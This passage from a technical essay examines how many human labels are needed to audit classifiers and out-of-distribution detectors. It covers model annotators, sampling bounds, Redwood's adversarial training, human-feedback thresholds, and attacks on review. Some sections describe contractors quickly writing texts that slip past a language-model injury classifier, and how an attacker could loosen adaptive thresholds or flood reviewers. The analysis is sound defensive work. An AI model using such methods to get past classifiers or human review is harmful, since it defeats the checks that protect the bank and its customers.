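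Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are a more promising substitute because they can answer the annotator's questions directly. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators re-examine difficult ImageNet images on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, without telling them which label came from the model. In about half of the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. The researchers reasonably conclude that people and models together do better than either alone, but that models cannot simply replace people, because the annotators did not accept GPT-4o's label in the other half of the cases.

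These models are particularly bad at reporting that no label fits. Kisel and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. For images with no valid class, it gave an answer outside the list 16% of the time, compared with 5% for all images, and otherwise named a class that wasn't in the image. The instructions allowed no correct answer for these images, but allowing one may not be enough. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave seven open models an explicit "unknown" option. Under heavy noise, two of them chose it about 80% of the time and the others at most 16%. When there was no image at all, six of the seven practically never chose it. Stated confidence may not help much either. In an example from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a version of Claude correctly placed a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence, then placed a heavily blurred copy at Lake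 Como with 75% confidence.

Newer models do better on images that are clear enough to judge, and the wording of the question matters. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to sort generated images into four groups and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Asking for one of the four labels gave a kappa of 0.46, while asking a chain of simpler questions gave 0.58. The kappa between two people was 0.70. This favours asking a model the two annotator questions separately rather than asking for a single verdict.

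Replacing human labels with a model's can change a conclusion even when the two agree well on average. In four of five experiments in *DifFRACT* (2026), a vision-language model agreed with individual annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But one effect fell from 7.9 percentage points with human labels to 2.5 with the model's and was no longer statistically significant.

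Attacked images are a harder test for a model annotator, because it is also a neural network and the same changes may fool it. On the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the robust classifier, GPT-4 gave the original label 44% of the time. The human average reported for the full set implies that people would do so about 64% of the time on the same images. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might close that gap. The bank would still need to compare such a model with people on altered cheques before relying on it to label them, because agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't show how it handles an attack.

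## How the costs grow with the size of the input space

Whether the bank can afford human labels depends on how many it needs. The number of possible images is a poor guide to this. It grows too fast for anyone to check every image, but a well-chosen sample of labels need not grow with it.

### Counting the inputs

An image with n pixel values, each with k possible levels, can take kⁿ forms. The table gives the count for several sizes and the time a computer would need to classify every image at a billion per second.

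| Images | Number of possible images | Time to classify all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 by 5, black or white | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 7 by 7, black or white | 2⁴⁹ | 6.5 days |
| 8 by 8, black or white | 2⁶⁴ | 585 years |
| 10 by 10, black or white | 2¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ years |
| MNIST size, 256 grey levels | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | about 10¹⁸⁷¹ years |
| CIFAR size, colour | about 10⁷³⁹⁸ | about 10⁷³⁸¹ years |
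| 224 by 224, colour | about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ | about 10³⁶²⁴⁹¹ years |

The first row is the toy set that Liu and colleagues used to check their sampler. Each extra black-or-white pixel doubles the number of possible images, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more pixels in the same time. Enumerating every image is easy at 5 by 5 pixels but infeasible at 10 by 10, which is still far smaller than the images a bank would scan. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) gives the same calculation for a network with 100 two-valued weights, where a full search at one configuration per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

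Text inputs become too numerous to list just as quickly. The 10⁸ sequences of eight digits are few enough to list, but GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹¹⁷ sequences of 25 tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore had to sample sequences when they compared real language models.

### Queries, sampler steps and labels

Sampling requires model queries, sampler steps and labels. A model query is one call to the classifier, a sampler step is one proposed change in a random walk through the input space, and a label is one human judgement. The numbers required grow for different reasons, and a method that reduces one can increase another.

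For an observer who only monitors incoming inputs, the number of queries grows with traffic. Checking 10,000 cheques takes 10,000 queries with a score that uses one prediction per cheque, and about 2.6 million with the full noise test. Image size affects that number only if the test needs a gradient, which the observer has to estimate pixel by pixel.

Sampler steps depend much more on image size. The plain Wang–Landau walk that Liu and colleagues ran on MNIST-size images took 60 million steps in ten days, or about 70 per second. They could not have divided the time simply by adding computers, because two walks that update the same histogram give wrong counts.

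The sampler also needs steps to space out its samples. Liu and colleagues allowed 50,000 pixel changes between images, or about 64 per pixel, so the 200 images they collected for each range of logits took about 10 million changes. At the same rate per pixel value, a CIFAR-size image would need about 200,000 changes between samples and a 224 by 224 colour image about 9.6 million. This is a rough extrapolation, since newer samplers can change many pixels in one step and a more complicated network may need longer walks. Liu and colleagues left ImageNet-size images to future samplers. In the later OmniInput work, Liu and colleagues chose the small language model DistilBERT because they were concerned about the sampler's efficiency.

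Labels behave differently. The error in a share estimated from a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, which is why a national opinion poll doesn't need many more respondents than a city one. For OmniInput, the total is the number of bins times the labels per bin:

| Model | Bins | Labels per bin | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits, 0 or 1 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
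| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or car | 299 | about 100 | about 29,900 |
| DistilBERT, 66-token texts | 15 | about 200 | about 3,000 |

The CIFAR input space is about 10⁵⁵¹⁰ times as large as MNIST's, but the CIFAR model used only 15 times as many labels. It used more because the researchers chose more bins and more images per bin, not because the space is larger. For comparison, Liu and colleagues point out that MNIST has 60,000 labelled images.

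A bin with more varied images needs more labels. If people answer only yes or no and a share r of the images is good, the standard error after n independent labels is √(r(1 − r)/n). For 50 labels, that is 7 percentage points when half the images are good, 4 points when a tenth are good and 0 when all or none are good. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. Liu and colleagues think their curve settled after 40 to 50 labels per bin because the sampled images followed patterns the model had learned. A model that gave the same output to more varied images would need more labels per bin.

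Sorting inputs by several outputs at once multiplies the number of bins, and therefore the number of labels needed. With 40 bins for each of two logits, there are 1,600 combinations, which require 80,000 labels at 50 per combination. This increase comes from describing the output in more detail, not from using larger images.

A narrow question can need very few labels. Precision, unlike recall, can be estimated from a small sample because it depends largely on the largest accepted bin. Labeling 50 inputs from that bin can work about as well as labeling 2,000 spread over all the bins.

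### What an empty sample rules out

Suppose people label n random inputs and find no case of the kind they are looking for. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They give it for samples larger than 30.

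| Random labels, no case found | Highest rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

The second row applies to the samples of 200 images in which Liu and colleagues looked for digits. Finding no digits in a sample that size rules out only rates above 1.5%. If 1% of the images in a range of logits were digits, a sample of 200 would still contain none about 13% of the time, and that 1% could be an enormous number of images. There is good reason to think the real share is far lower, because so few arrangements of pixels look like a digit, but 200 labels could not have established this.

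The rule also assumes that the draws are independent and the labels are correct. Labeling two hundred near copies of one image provides little more information than labeling one of them.

### A failure that takes 30,000 labels to find

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured a very low failure rate directly in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). The task was to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any character. A language model wrote the continuations, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

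The test set had 100,033 random snippets. At least two people labelled each one, with a third breaking ties, so the test took more than 200,000 judgements. People found injuries in 2,447 snippets, and each of four versions of the classifier missed two or three of them, or about 0.002% to 0.003% of all snippets.

At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone labelling random snippets would have to label about 30,000 to expect one failure, which would cost roughly $10,000. Labelling that many gives only about a 60% chance of finding at least one failure. A 95% chance takes 100,000 labels, or about $33,000 at the same price. Skipping the snippets that the classifier rejects, which can't be failures, would help only a little because it rejected only about a quarter of random snippets.

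These failure counts are also too small to compare classifiers. Two failures in 100,000 are compatible with true rates from about 0.0002% to 0.007%, so a difference between two and three failures doesn't show which classifier is more reliable. Ziegler and colleagues therefore describe random sampling as a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers.

Contractors who deliberately searched for failures took an average of 20 minutes to write a description of an injury that the original classifier would accept. With a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, they took 13 minutes, so each failure cost about $8, roughly a thousandth as much as one found by random labelling. These texts are adversarial only in the broad sense, because the contractors could write anything and did not have to start from a correctly classified text.

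Finding a failure in twenty minutes shows that failures exist and are easy to find, but doesn't show how often ordinary stories produce one. Labelling random snippets gives an estimate of that rate, but can miss real improvements. After training on the contractors' texts, the classifier took about twice as long to defeat as before (44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it), but it still missed two injuries on the random snippets, the same number as the original classifier.

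### Sending flagged inputs to people

A bank can ask people to review the inputs that a detector flags instead of labeling randomly chosen ones. Suppose it receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them abnormal, and the detector catches 95% of the abnormal inputs but wrongly flags 5% of the normal ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
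| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Reviewers see 590 cases instead of 10,000, and 95 of them, or 16%, are abnormal, compared with 1% if they picked inputs at random. At half a minute each, the flagged cases take about five hours instead of 83. Reviewers still spend most of that time on normal inputs, and how much depends on the false-alarm rate. Reducing it from 5% to 1% would cut the reviews to 194, about half of them abnormal.

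The assumed detector is better than most detectors that use only outputs. On ImageNet, Shijo and colleagues' ATLI missed almost half of the OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. With those error rates, the bank's reviewers would see about 547 cases, almost as many as before, but only about 52 would be abnormal.

The 5 missed inputs are much harder to find than the first 95. Only one in 1,882 unflagged inputs is a missed one, so searching for them at random would require more labels per case than the original problem did.

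### Checking some of the rest

The bank also needs to know how many inputs it misses, which it can't learn from labels for flagged cases alone. One solution is to review every flagged input plus a random fraction of the others, then weight the randomly chosen ones to account for those left unreviewed.

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses a fraction of 20%, so each abnormal input found in the random check counts as five. In the bank's case, people would label all 590 flagged inputs and about 1,882 of the rest, or about 2,472 inputs instead of 10,000. On average, they would find one of the five missed inputs, count it as five and get the correct total of 100.

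The estimate is right on average but noisy in any one batch. The check has a 33% chance of finding none of the five, in which case the bank would estimate that it had missed none.

*Stratified sampling* is a more general version of the same idea. The observer divides the inputs into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. OmniInput does this with its output bins. Suppose the bank wants to estimate how many of its 10,000 inputs are abnormal but can label only 600. If it draws all 600 at random, the standard error is about 39, which is large for a true value of 100. If it draws 300 from the flagged group and 300 from the unflagged group, the standard error falls to about 15. Random sampling would need about 3,000 labels to match that.

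Stratification lowers the standard error of the overall estimate, but the 3/n rule for rare events still applies within each group. The 300 labels from the unflagged group have an 85% chance of including none of the five missed inputs. If they include none, a miss rate of up to 1%, or 94 missed inputs, remains plausible.

It also needs correct group sizes. The bank knows that it flagged 590 inputs, but OmniInput has to estimate the size of each bin with a sampler, and more labels can't correct an error in those sizes.

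### Thresholds that people adjust

Vishwakarma and colleagues use the labels both to set the detector's threshold and to measure its errors. The usual threshold, the one used for FPR95, doesn't guarantee any limit on how many OOD inputs the detector accepts. On the OpenOOD benchmark, detectors with such thresholds accepted between 60% and 96% of OOD inputs. The paper calls an accepted OOD input a false positive, whereas a false alarm usually means an in-distribution input flagged as OOD.

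Their method works with any score, so an observer could use it with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It goes as follows:

1. Send every input to a person until there is enough evidence for a safe threshold.
2. From the labels so far, estimate the share of OOD inputs that each possible threshold would accept.
3. Add a safety margin for the uncertainty in that estimate.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping the estimate plus the margin at or below a limit, such as 5%.
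5. From then on, label every flagged input and a random 20% of the accepted ones, and keep updating the threshold.

The margin shrinks as the number N of identified OOD inputs grows. Before the first threshold, the version in their experiments is

margin = 0.5 · √([ln ln(0.75N) + ln(1/δ)]/N)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, set to 0.2. At N = 354, the margin is about 4.8%, just under the 5% limit.

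This explains their measurements on simulated scores. When 20% of the inputs were OOD, people had to label the first 1,770 inputs before the method found a safe threshold. The number was 3,549 at 10%, 7,054 at 5% and 14,167 at 2.5%. In each case, about 354 of the labeled inputs were OOD. At the bank's rate of 1%, people would therefore have to label about 35,000 inputs before the detector could accept any on its own, and the bank has received only 10,000. To get close to the best possible threshold, within one percentage point of the 5% limit, the method needed about 40,000 inputs at 20% OOD and 93,000 at 2.5%, though not all of those needed labels.

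The method has a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of OOD inputs accepted stays within the limit at all times once enough of them have arrived. The proof uses a wider margin than the experiments, which rely on constants tuned by simulation. With the proven margin, 1,000 candidate thresholds and the same δ, finding the first safe threshold would take about 16,600 OOD inputs instead of 354. If 1% of inputs are OOD, that means labelling about 1.7 million inputs. The proof shows that the approach is sound, but a bank that used the tuned constants would be relying on the simulations.

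Both versions assume that inputs arrive independently from a fixed mixture. A change in the share of OOD inputs does not break the limit, but a change in the kind of OOD inputs can. In one experiment, the OOD inputs changed after 50,000 arrivals. Using only recent labels let the method detect the change sooner, but a small window kept the margin wide and the threshold too conservative. The safest response that Vishwakarma and colleagues tried was to discard the old labels as soon as the method detected a change and send every input to people again.

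Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, go further and retrain the score itself on the OOD inputs that people identify. In a test that started with the energy score, this raised the acceptance rate for in-distribution inputs by more than 40% compared with adjusting the threshold alone, and OOD acceptance stayed below 5%. The new score is a small neural network that reads the classifier's internal features, so an observer with access only to outputs couldn't run it in this form.

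Retraining also weakens the link between theory and practice. The proof in *ASAT* covers a cautious variant that sets each threshold using only labels collected after the current score was trained. The experiments instead reuse all earlier labels, or a recent window of them, and use a tuned margin. When the kind of OOD input changed, ASAT at first exceeded the limit by more than the simpler method did, because its score had specialized in the old kind. It then recovered and accepted more in-distribution inputs than the simpler method. Yamada and colleagues also assume that the human labels are correct, which is optimistic for tasks like ImageNet, where trained annotators often couldn't say whether a photograph fitted any class.

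### Trading queries for labels

When labels are hard to get and queries are easy to make, an observer can sometimes query the model more times for each labelled input. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) studies this for *calibration*, which means, for example, that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The observer has correct labels for a two-class task but can't see the model's probabilities.

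Some language-model services let the user add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. If the model answers A or B and the user subtracts 2.2 from A's logit, the model will still answer A only if its original probability for A was at least 90%. The user can estimate the calibration error with one such query per labelled example, varying the probability threshold between examples.

Plaud and colleagues prove that, with one yes-or-no query for each of N labelled examples, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) when the probabilities are visible. Going by these bounds, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 316 times as many labels with one query each, but only 32 times as many with full probabilities. Plaud and colleagues leave open whether a better one-query method exists.

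An observer who can make repeated queries could recover each hidden probability by halving its possible range with each query. Ten queries narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point. Plaud and colleagues rule this out to limit the number of queries, but if an expert has to label each example, ten queries will often cost less than the extra labels.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

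All of these savings depend on assumptions about how inputs arrive, and an attacker can violate most of those assumptions. The 3/n rule, the clearest case, limits the failure rate only among inputs like those in the sample. An attacker who finds one altered 3 that fools the classifier can submit it as often as the bank allows. Redwood's original classifier failed on only about 1 in 50,000 random snippets, but a contractor could defeat it in 20 minutes.

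Random checks are more reliable if the bank chooses them after the inputs arrive and the attacker can't predict the choice. The weighted count is then a fair estimate of what has already happened, even if an attacker picked every input. It can't be used to predict what the attacker will do next, and the checks offer little protection against a single attempt. If each accepted input has a 20% chance of being checked, one forgery escapes review 80% of the time, while the chance that twenty all escape is about 1%.

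An attacker could manipulate an adjustable threshold by first submitting many images that are easy to recognize as OOD, such as static. People would label them correctly, the estimated acceptance rate would fall, and the method would relax its threshold. The attacker could then switch to letters that look like digits. Nobody in these papers tested such an attack, but Yamada and colleagues observed the same effect without an attacker. The limit was exceeded when OOD inputs changed from easy to hard, but not when they changed from hard to easy.

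An attacker can also use up the reviewers' time. Five thousand squares of static could add 5,000 cases to the bank's queue of 590. If the bank then reviews only a sample of the flagged cases, a real forgery is more likely to get through. Limiting submissions per customer would help more than a better score.

In both feedback methods, people label an input only as in-distribution or OOD. A reviewer who sees that the altered 3 is still readable will probably label it in-distribution. The method would then treat the forgery as a normal input that it had flagged by mistake. It could learn from the forgery only if the bank also stored the classifier's prediction of 8.
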